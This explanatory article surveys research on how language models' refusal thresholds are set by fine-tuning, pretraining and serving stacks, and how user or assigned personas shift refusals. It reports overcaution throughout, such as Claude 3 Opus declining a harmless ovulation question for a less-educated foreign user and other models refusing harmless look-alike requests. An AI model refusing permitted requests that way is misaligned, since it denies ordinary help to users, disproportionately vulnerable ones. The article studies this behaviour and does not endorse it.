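# Where language models' refusal thresholds come from, and how persona sensitivity differs between open-weight and closed models

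## What refusal thresholds and personas are, and how models are trained and served

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, answer questions and follow instructions. Chat models also decline some requests, and they differ in which ones. The same model can answer a request or decline it depending on how the prompt describes the person asking.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three chat models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. One harmless question was on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, answered correctly without a biography and for the other users in the study. For a foreign user with little schooling, it declined, called the subject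 a personal medical matter and suggested a topic closer to the user's interests, such as fishing or old cars. Over all the questions, Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of the time for less-educated foreign users and 3.61% of the time with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such rise. The study counted any reply that chose none of the options as a refusal, so the Claude figure includes some replies in which the model said it did not know.

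Newer models still show the effect. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.3% of a set of harmless tasks when it had no information about the user, 27.8% when it had a short biography, and 32.4% when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition.

Cases like these raise the questions of what sets the point at which a model refuses and whether knowing who tuned the model helps predict how much a persona will change its refusals.

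### How developers train a chat model

Training runs in stages, and each stage normally starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

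In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Its developers then trained it on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. This stage is called "midtraining", and a shorter run on long documents followed it. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not yet had a separate stage of instruction or safety training. Olmo 3's midtraining text deliberately includes instruction data and worked reasoning, so its base model has already seen material that resembles the next stage.

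Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, including any refusals among them. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that replies without a visible chain of reasoning, was trained on about 2.2 million examples at this stage, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

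Developers next train the model on preferences between answers, in one of two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. It takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Under either method, a developer who wants the model to decline a request can mark the refusal as the better answer. The "better" answer need not reflect a human choice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the preferred answer is whatever Qwen3-32B wrote and the rejected one is whatever the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote.

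The last training stage for many recent models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct or a reply follows a stated constraint. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeats the training of a small Olmo 2 model, lists math problems and instruction constraints as the data for this stage.

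Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how. It can happen in any of these stages, or in several. The sequence of stages can also vary. For example, SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, and the experimental RL-Zero variants skip SFT and DPO.

A model's tuning origin means who post-trained it, with what data and method, and from which base model. Even a well-documented origin can involve several organizations. The Allen Institute tuned Olmo 3, but many of the answers it used for training came from OpenAI and Alibaba models.

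### Refusal threshold and persona sensitivity

A model's refusal threshold is how risky a request must look before the model declines it more often than not. Persona sensitivity is how much the model's refusal rate on a fixed set of requests changes when only the persona changes. How readily a model refuses doesn't determine how sensitive it is to personas. For example, a model that rarely refuses on average might still refuse much more often for some personas than for others.

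A simple equation keeps them separate:

**logit P(refuse) = a(r − t) + b**

P(refuse) is the probability that the model declines. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero when P is 50%. The term r is how risky the request looks on the researcher's chosen scale, and t is the threshold on that scale. The steepness a determines how abruptly the model goes from answering to refusing as r passes t. The last term, b, is the shift due to the persona. It is zero when there is no persona, positive when the persona makes refusal more likely and negative when it makes it less likely. A persona moves the 50% point from t to t − b/a.

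Suppose a researcher grades requests from 1 to 5, and a model has a = 2 and t = 3. A persona with b = 1 then has these effects:

| Apparent risk r | Refusal rate, no persona | Refusal rate, with persona | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 4.7% | +2.9 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | +15.0 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 73.1% | +23.1 |
| 4 | 88.1% | 95.3% | +7.2 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 99.3% | +1.1 |

The shift b is the same in every row, but the change in refusal rate ranges from about 1 percentage point to 23. Measured persona sensitivity therefore depends on which requests a study uses. Two models with the same b will appear to differ in persona sensitivity if one model's threshold is in the middle of the test set's range and the other's is well outside it.

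Actual refusals can be steeper than this. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) graded 300 requests on ten topics from level 1 (clearly safe) to level 5 (clearly harmful) and gave them to four models. The refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. If we take these rates at face value and assume that the levels are evenly spaced, t is just under level 4 and a is about 6 per level. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. This is weaker evidence, because each request generally came in three wordings, so the only possible rates were 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

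Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, fit the same kind of curve to a related decision, whether a model agrees that using a tool is wise, given a score for how much the tool would help. Across 44 open models, the slope tended to rise with size within a family. The crossing point did not follow this pattern, and two releases of one 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had crossing points on opposite sides of zero. The results also show how such a curve can mislead. A plain step function predicted held-out answers just as well. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined crossing points, the rate of "yes" never reached one half, so the crossing point was an extrapolation. A refusal curve's crossing point would also be an extrapolation for a model that never refuses half of any group of test requests.

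It is an empirical question whether context mainly moves b, as the equation assumes, or also changes how well a model tells risky requests from safe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, come close to testing it. They kept the requests fixed for each of 13 models and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. From the share of unsafe requests a model refused (H) and the share of safe ones it refused (F), they calculated two quantities:

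- discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is high when refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones;
- the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is low when the model refuses readily.

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. The type of system prompt had a much larger effect on the criterion than on discriminability (partial eta squared, an effect size between 0 and 1, was 0.286 versus 0.080). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The prompts stated safety priorities and did not describe personas, so the result makes a separate b plausible but does not establish how personas affect refusal.

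A single t per model is also a simplification, because real models' thresholds vary by subject. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on five of eight medical and biological test sets, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. Within one set on rare diseases, the model refused nearly every case of inborn metabolic disease but answered far more of the adult-onset autoimmune cases. Filters around the model may account for some of these refusals, but an average over the five sets would still be a poor guide to any one of them.

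### Two kinds of persona, two kinds of refusal

A user persona is the information in the prompt, stated or implied, about the person asking. An assigned persona is a character or role the model is told to adopt. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction, treating user personas under "personalisation" and assigned personas under "role-playing".

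A user persona can be unrelated to the request. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) first introduced a user to GPT-3.5 in the first person, for example "Sarah", a Midwesterner who supports the Minnesota Vikings football team, and then asked something like how people cheat on tests. Persona sensitivity is not a fault in itself, because some personas are relevant. A user who mentions a plan to hurt a neighbour, for example, has given the model a reason to decline.

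Assigned personas are set by instructions to the model. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) assigned models characters that included sportspeople and historical dictators, and estimated the effect of each on refusal with a logistic regression. The persona coefficients in such a regression correspond to b. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) also fit a logistic regression, for 15 personas and 16 open-weight models. The coefficient for a Black persona was 2.62, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 14 relative to the baseline persona; for a man it was 0.06. The prompts asked how a person of a given kind would label a text, which is a weaker form of assignment than telling the model to be that person. Studies use the word "persona" for all of these set-ups, but a result for one may not hold for another.

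The type of request matters as much as the type of persona. Safety fine-tuning is meant to make models decline harmful requests. Declining a harmless one is a false refusal, which often happens because the request superficially resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a computer program. The ovulation question is another example. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested only ordinary text classification tasks, yet models refused on average 14.68% of the time when rating how offensive a text was, 5.64% when rating politeness, and 1.37% when judging whether one sentence followed from another.

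Lowering t in the equation raises refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so a higher refusal rate alone does not show that a model has become better at spotting harm.

### Open-weight and API-served models

A model's weights are the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. An API-served model runs on a provider's computers, and users send it requests through the provider's application programming interface (API). A closed model is one that people can reach only this way.

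Developers can release a model's weights without releasing everything researchers need to study its training. Ettinger and colleagues reserve "fully open" for families such as Olmo, whose developers also publish data and intermediate checkpoints. They note that the open-weight Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Without a base model, researchers cannot compare refusals before and after post-training.

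The two kinds of access overlap because companies often serve open-weight models through APIs. Gondil, for example, queried Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B through the hosting company Together AI, alongside closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model is open-weight if its developer released the weights, regardless of how a study accessed it.

How a user reaches a model matters because a provider may run it inside a serving stack of filters, hidden instructions and account rules. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals from model-level refusals. In a system-level refusal, the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model itself declines in words. The user sees a failed request in both cases.

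There are three competing views of where the refusal threshold comes from. The fine-tuning view is that safety fine-tuning sets it. The pretraining view is that pretraining data partly determines it before any refusal training. The serving-stack view is that some of what looks like a closed model's threshold comes from the service around the model.

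## The view that fine-tuning sets the refusal threshold

The case for the fine-tuning view is that developers can give a refusal threshold to a model that had almost none, then move it by changing the training examples or the reward.

Fine-tuning already affected refusals in early chat models. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from a model, for example by seeking help with a bank robbery. The workers compared two replies at each turn, and the researchers used these comparisons for RLHF, together with a separate set about helpfulness. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons were far easier to provoke than models trained on both sets.

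The resulting assistant was also overcautious. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up paper from the same company, it often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. It behaved this way because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

SFT can have the same effects with very little data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, made a LLaMA model substantially safer. With too many safety examples, models refused safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the same method to three newer base models, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe refusals. The two larger models rejected over 90%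 of harmful prompts and the smallest about 75%, but rejection of harmless look-alikes also exceeded 20%.

### How the mix of examples moves the threshold

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

**L = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)**

In SFT, ℓ is the negative log-probability of the target reply. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and a higher α puts more emphasis on refusing.

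A simplified case shows why α should move the threshold. Suppose that a model can judge a request only by its apparent risk r, and that training only has to settle whether to refuse. Let h(r) and n(r) be the numbers of harmful and harmless training examples at that level of risk. The refusal probability that minimises the loss is then given by

**logit P(refuse) = ln[h(r)/n(r)] + ln[α/(1 − α)]**

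If the first term rises in a straight line, a(r − t₀), this is the refusal curve from the previous section, with its threshold at

**t = t₀ − (1/a) ln[α/(1 − α)]**

With a = 2 and t₀ = 3, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the threshold from about 3.7 to 2.3. At α = 1 there is no finite threshold, and the model refuses everything.

The formula may also explain why a few hundred refusals can be enough to set the threshold. That depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless examples at each level of risk, and ordinary instruction data contains few requests that look dangerous. This also means that few examples teach the model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

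Xue and colleagues tested two values of α. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had modified to answer nearly everything, and fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o then rewrote those harmful requests as harmless ones, keeping as much of the content as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Further rewrites moved step by step away from the original, ending with a general question about obtaining office documents that didn't mention the cabinet.

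| Harmless test requests | Refused before training | Refused at α = 0.2 | Refused at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful originals | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The results at α = 1 are close to what the formula predicts. But two values are too few to trace a curve, and the study identified refusals by keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot".

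The choice of harmless examples also made a large difference. The model refused 96% of grade-school math problems when Xue and colleagues trained it with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, but 1% when they instead used 248 harmless examples built from the rewritten requests. However, on one set of harmful requests, the model trained with the smaller set failed to refuse 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% after training with Alpaca. The simplified formula, which places a threshold on a single scale of risk, cannot explain the math refusals, because math problems look about as safe as a request can.

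Reinforcement learning spread refusal less widely. The Alpaca version, trained with a rule-based reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, refused no math problems, but its refusal rate on one set of harmless look-alikes rose from 10% to 67%.

### How refusal spreads to harmless look-alikes

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the spread through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another. After a small training step on a harmful request x and a refusal, the change in the probability of refusing another request x′ is roughly

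**ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)**

K compares the gradients of the model's outputs for two requests. It is large when parameter changes that alter the reply to one request also alter the reply to the other. If a harmless request has a large K with many harmful ones, each training step that teaches the model to refuse the harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one.

The study measured K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and stayed about the same throughout training, so standard SFT did little to separate the two groups.

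Refusals begin to spread to harmless prompts early in fine-tuning. The study followed three prompts while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B: one about "terminating" people the user dislikes, one about eliminating jobs at a company, and one about how hurricanes form. Even for the hurricane question, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single prompt and adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals. An intervention provides stronger evidence. When the researchers trained models to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently before teaching them to refuse, false refusals fell and the models kept most of their safety.

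Copying weights from a safety-trained model can also transfer false refusals along with proper ones, though it doesn't always. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, took pairs of models with the same architecture, only one of which had safety training, and copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other. They tested the hybrids on requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair, copying only the feed-forward weights (those that process each token separately) made the hybrid refuse 27 of 30 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and 11 of 30 harmless requests. Copying only the attention weights, which combine information across tokens, made it refuse 10 of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. In the other pair, copying the feed-forward weights made the hybrid refuse 17 of 30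 harmful requests and none of five harmless ones.

### The first word of a refusal

Many refusals in the training data open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps explain why chat models' refusals on very different subjects depend heavily on one direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers usually estimate this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

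The argument starts at the last layer. The model converts its activation vector h into a probability for every possible next token. It does this with a matrix W, which holds one vector w for each token. Suppose that the correct first token of a refusal is k. The loss is −ln p(k), and its gradient with respect to h is

**g = Wp − wₖ**

Here p is the list of probabilities the model currently assigns, so Wp is an average of all the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards wₖ and away from Wp.

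If every refusal begins with "I", wₖ is the same whether the request concerns bombs, fraud or malware. The Wp term varies with the prompt, but unless it cancels the shared term, these requests all push activations in a similar direction. Answers to harmless requests begin in many different ways, so those requests should not push activations as strongly in any one direction. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests is then a refusal direction.

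Training changes parameters rather than activations, so the shift in h also depends on how the parameters affect h. To first order, the shift is −ηJJᵀg, where η is the step size and J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the parameters. Labunets measured these shifts in a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 chat model. Training steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, most clearly in a middle layer, while steps towards random English words moved them the opposite way.

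Labunets also calculated how concentrated the push should be, using "stable rank", a measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively covers. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it is

**stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common token)**

It equals 1 if all refusals start the same way and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 openings. The measured activation shifts had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts, close to those of the model's actual refusal activations.

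In a further test, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different refusal openings. More varied openings spread the activations over more directions. The experiment also shows how freely developers can use fine-tuning to choose what a model refuses, since these questions needed no refusal.

The evidence for this account is incomplete because it comes from one small model and was measured on the finished model, not during its original training run. The main axis of the shifts also matched the refusal direction only partly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 in the middle layer (1 would be perfect alignment). But the timing fits, because the refusal direction had little effect on refusals in the base model and was in place after SFT. Personas might change refusals by moving activations along this direction.

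### How the wording of training refusals matters

If repeated openings shape refusal, rewording the replies should change a model's behaviour even when the requests stay the same. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* by fine-tuning four base models, each on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and changing only how the safety replies were written. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on two public test sets, XSTest (harmless prompts that look harmful) and MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests).

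| Safety replies in training | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal statement | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

In the second row, adding "Thank you for asking!" to every reason lowered the share of look-alikes answered by 27 percentage points, compared with 32 points for a refusal statement. Because "Thank you for asking!" is not a refusal, much of the harm seems to come from having a fixed opening at all. This fits Labunets's account, although Kim and Kim did not measure gradients.

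Removing the refusal statement both raised the threshold and helped the model tell the two kinds of request apart. By the measures from the previous section, discriminability (d′) rises from about 1.8 in the first row to 2.1 in the fifth, and the criterion (c) rises from about −1.2 to −0.5. The gain in discriminability is larger on AdvBench, where both versions answered 2% of harmful requests.

Fine-tuning can also tie refusals to single words. Kim and Kim made five training sets, each with refusal statements only on requests containing a particular word, such as "shoot" or "steal". Training on the "shoot" set cut the share of harmless "shoot" questions answered from 88% to 72%, while none of the other four sets lowered it. The "money" set cut the share of harmless "money" questions answered from 60% to 36%, but each of the other sets also cut it to 42%.

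### Refusals in public training data

Developers rarely publish the refusals they train on. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, searched public post-training datasets and sorted 8,650 refusals into 16 categories in two groups. In "should not" refusals, the model declines for reasons such as law, privacy or dangerous information. In "cannot" refusals, it lacks something it needs, such as a skill, a fact or the ability to produce images.

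More than half of the refusals (4,894) came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A model fine-tuned on such logs learns to imitate earlier models' refusals, so part of its threshold may come from another developer's tuning. Another 120 refusals came from Alpaca, which the experiments above used for ordinary, harmless examples. The researchers found refusals by searching for text similar to refusals they already had, so these counts do not show how common refusals are in each dataset.

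The collection contained no refusals about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so a model trained only on these examples would have to generalise from other subjects to refuse such requests. Many refusals also gave no reason, which made them hard to classify. In a subset of 501 chosen for variety, all four annotators agreed on a single category for only 27%. Missing reasons may also affect training. In Kim and Kim's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of the harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones after training on refusals without reasons, and 71% after training on reasons alone.

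Safety refusals and refusals due to missing knowledge also overlap inside models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 213 matched sets of prompts in six models. The activation shifts for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced general ability, while the opposite order largely preserved it. Examples that teach a model to admit ignorance could therefore affect its safety threshold, although the study chose clear cases that all six models handled correctly.

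### How rewards shape refusals

In reinforcement learning, the threshold depends on which replies earn more. Human raters can set it by accident, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from OpenAI that sets it through a written policy instead. The policy sorts requests into categories and assigns each category one of three responses:

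- a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help;
- a soft refusal, such as an empathetic reply that still declines to describe methods of self-harm;
- compliance.

A second language model grades each reply on simple yes-or-no statements, such as whether it apologises or judges the user. The total reward is

**R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ**

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a feature of the reply, such as the probability that one of the statements is true, and developers fit the weights wᵢ so that replies rank in the order the policy requires. The method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure combining safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings and 95.8 for a helpfulness-only baseline. To lower the threshold for a subject, a developer can reassign its category from compliance to refusal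 and retrain, without collecting new human ratings.

Newer designs give less credit for simply refusing. A refusal scores 0 for harmlessness under the labelling guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for models that handle both images and text, unless it offers a useful next step or tries to reduce harm. OpenAI has made a broader change, which it calls "safe completions". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse or comply according to the user's apparent intent, answered the technically worded request and refused the blunter one.

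Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, instead scores the reply:

**r = h × s**

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A useful alternative counts towards h even if the reply declines the original request. Suppose a detailed answer scores h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a refusal with alternatives scores 0.4 and 1. Their rewards (h × s) are 0.09, 0.6 and 0.4, so the model learns to give the overview. It learns to refuse only when no partial answer would earn more than a good refusal.

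Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and other post-training, one trained on refusals and the other on safe completions. This is some of the cleanest evidence for the fine-tuning view, because only the safety training was meant to differ. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties. Under the safe-completion policy, the model should still decline to give even general information if a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

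Safe completions also make a threshold harder to measure, because the model now has one point where it moves from a full answer to a limited one and another where it refuses. A study that counts limited answers as refusals will find a lower threshold than one that counts them as compliance. This problem is likely to grow. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a method for making refusals more constructive, describes a growing body of post-training research that has moved from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

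### What the case leaves unproved

These experiments show that fine-tuning can set a threshold, but they do not rule out an effect from earlier training. Each starts from a pretrained model, and none varies the pretraining data while keeping the fine-tuning the same.

The starting model seems to make a difference. After identical training on refusal statements followed by reasons, Kim and Kim's Llama model answered 39% of the XSTest look-alikes and their Mistral model answered 49%. The simplified formula for α allows for such differences because it takes the apparent risk of a request as given. At the start of fine-tuning, that apparent risk depends on what the model has already learned.

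Kim and Kim also got refusals without any fine-tuning. They gave base models a prompt with five example exchanges, two of which showed how to handle unsafe requests. When those two examples combined a refusal statement with a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 3% of those in MaliciousInstruct. Two examples could show the model how to decline but could hardly have taught it to recognise so many kinds of harmful request, so much of that ability must have come from pretraining.

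## The view that pretraining decides part of it

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied the pretraining text of small models while keeping the fine-tuning the same. They found that the text used at the end of pretraining affected how many refusals survived later training.

### Six models that differ only in their last pretraining text

Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source:

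- ordinary web text;
- web text selected with a different filter;
- writing about how AI systems should behave;
- safety text, which combined harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts;
- mathematical web text;
- synthetic educational text.

All six then went through identical SFT on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, and identical DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The DPO stage did not target safety, and it weakened refusal in every copy. Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion:

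**E = R(after SFT) − R(after DPO)**

R is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses. A text's "protection" is the erosion after ordinary web text minus the erosion after that text. The table gives averages over three training runs, in percentage points.

| Harmful test requests | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
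| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (harmful prompts only) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. Subtracting what each lost during DPO leaves about 57% and 64%. The final gap is about 7 points, smaller than the 8.2-point difference in their losses, because the safety-text model started 1.3 points lower. The two models also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability after SFT, so a developer testing them then would have had little reason to expect DPO to affect them differently.

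DPO raised both models' refusal thresholds, but it raised the safety-text model's by less. The log-odds of refusal fell by about 1.85 for the web-text model and 1.43 for the safety-text model. If the two refusal curves are equally steep, the safety-text model's threshold rose about a quarter less. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over three sets of requests with very different refusal rates.

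The result does not seem to come from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched for ten common phrases near the start of each reply, and a trained classifier agreed with this method on 97% to 99% of replies. They also removed test requests that appeared in the sources of the safety text, including almost a fifth of BeaverTails. In the one training run they checked, DPO changed the two models' parameters by nearly the same amount, so the safety-text model did not keep its refusals simply because it changed less.

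Safety text did not clearly make the model better at recognising harm. After DPO, the safety-text model also refused more harmless requests from OR-Bench, a test of false refusals, and the two models' replies showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness, as scored by a classifier. The safety-text model also scored 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability. On the measures from the first section, the safety text seems to have affected the criterion more than discriminability.

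### What the text contained and when it came

Neither the filtered web text nor the mathematical text protected refusals. The writing about AI behaviour had little overall effect, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. This is evidence against the idea that the safety-text model had simply practised the wording of refusals. Lu and colleagues suggest that critiques of unsafe replies may give refusals a firmer basis, but they did not identify a mechanism.

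The results for synthetic educational text complicate that explanation. After DPO, the overall refusal rate of the model trained on it was statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text model's, although the educational text did little to protect refusals on AdvBench. Three runs per model are too few to rule out a real difference, but text without a safety focus may sometimes protect refusals too. Even ordinary web text helped somewhat, since a copy that skipped the extra pretraining lost more under DPO, at 37.8 points.

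To test whether order mattered, the researchers trained two more models on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The model trained on safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points of refusal across the three test sets, while the one trained on it first lost 35.9 points. In this experiment, then, later training on web text largely undid the effect of the safety text.

### Other training methods and another model

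Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with different preference data, with reinforcement learning and with Pythia-1B, a model from another family. For reinforcement learning, they used two arithmetic tasks with automatically checked answers: finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Model and training after SFT | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text | Protection |
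|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on number targets | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Pythia, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The web-text and safety-text models learned the arithmetic about equally well, with 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy on the divisor task, for example. The Pythia comparison is less clean because the models already differed after SFT, when the safety-text version refused 79.6% of harmful requests and the web-text version refused 84.3%. The safety-text version still finished 10 points ahead, and it did not refuse more harmless OR-Bench requests.

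The protection shrank when the final text was a smaller share of the model's training. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, the 500 million tokens of final text equaled about 1% of earlier pretraining, and the protection was 9.1 points before overlapping test requests were removed. At 504 billion tokens, the share was about 0.1% and the protection averaged 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs, so it might have been zero. At 4 trillion tokens, the share was about 0.01% and the protection was 0.5 points.

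Shortening the final text at the original checkpoint had a similar effect. A window of 5 million tokens, about 0.01% of earlier training, gave almost no protection. A window of 50 million tokens, about 0.1%, gave a clear benefit, although the same share at the later checkpoint did not. The share of training may therefore not be the only factor, and a model that has trained for longer may also be harder to change.

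### Refusals in base models

SFT taught Lu and colleagues' models to refuse, but some models already refuse before SFT. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions, each formatted as a conversation with an assistant. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions.

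One possible explanation is that the pretraining data contained replies from earlier chatbots. Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, date from after the release of ChatGPT, and Gemma's developers had also filtered unsafe material from its pretraining text. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were different, though, and were often short and blunt. When the researchers artificially strengthened them, the model often generated statements that it did not understand or was incapable.

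The prompt can also greatly change a base model's refusal rate. According to the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when an opening sentence described a helpful and polite assistant, although in many of these replies it also claimed to be incompetent. Refusals can therefore depend on the character the prompt describes even before post-training, which makes it hard to assign a base model a single threshold.

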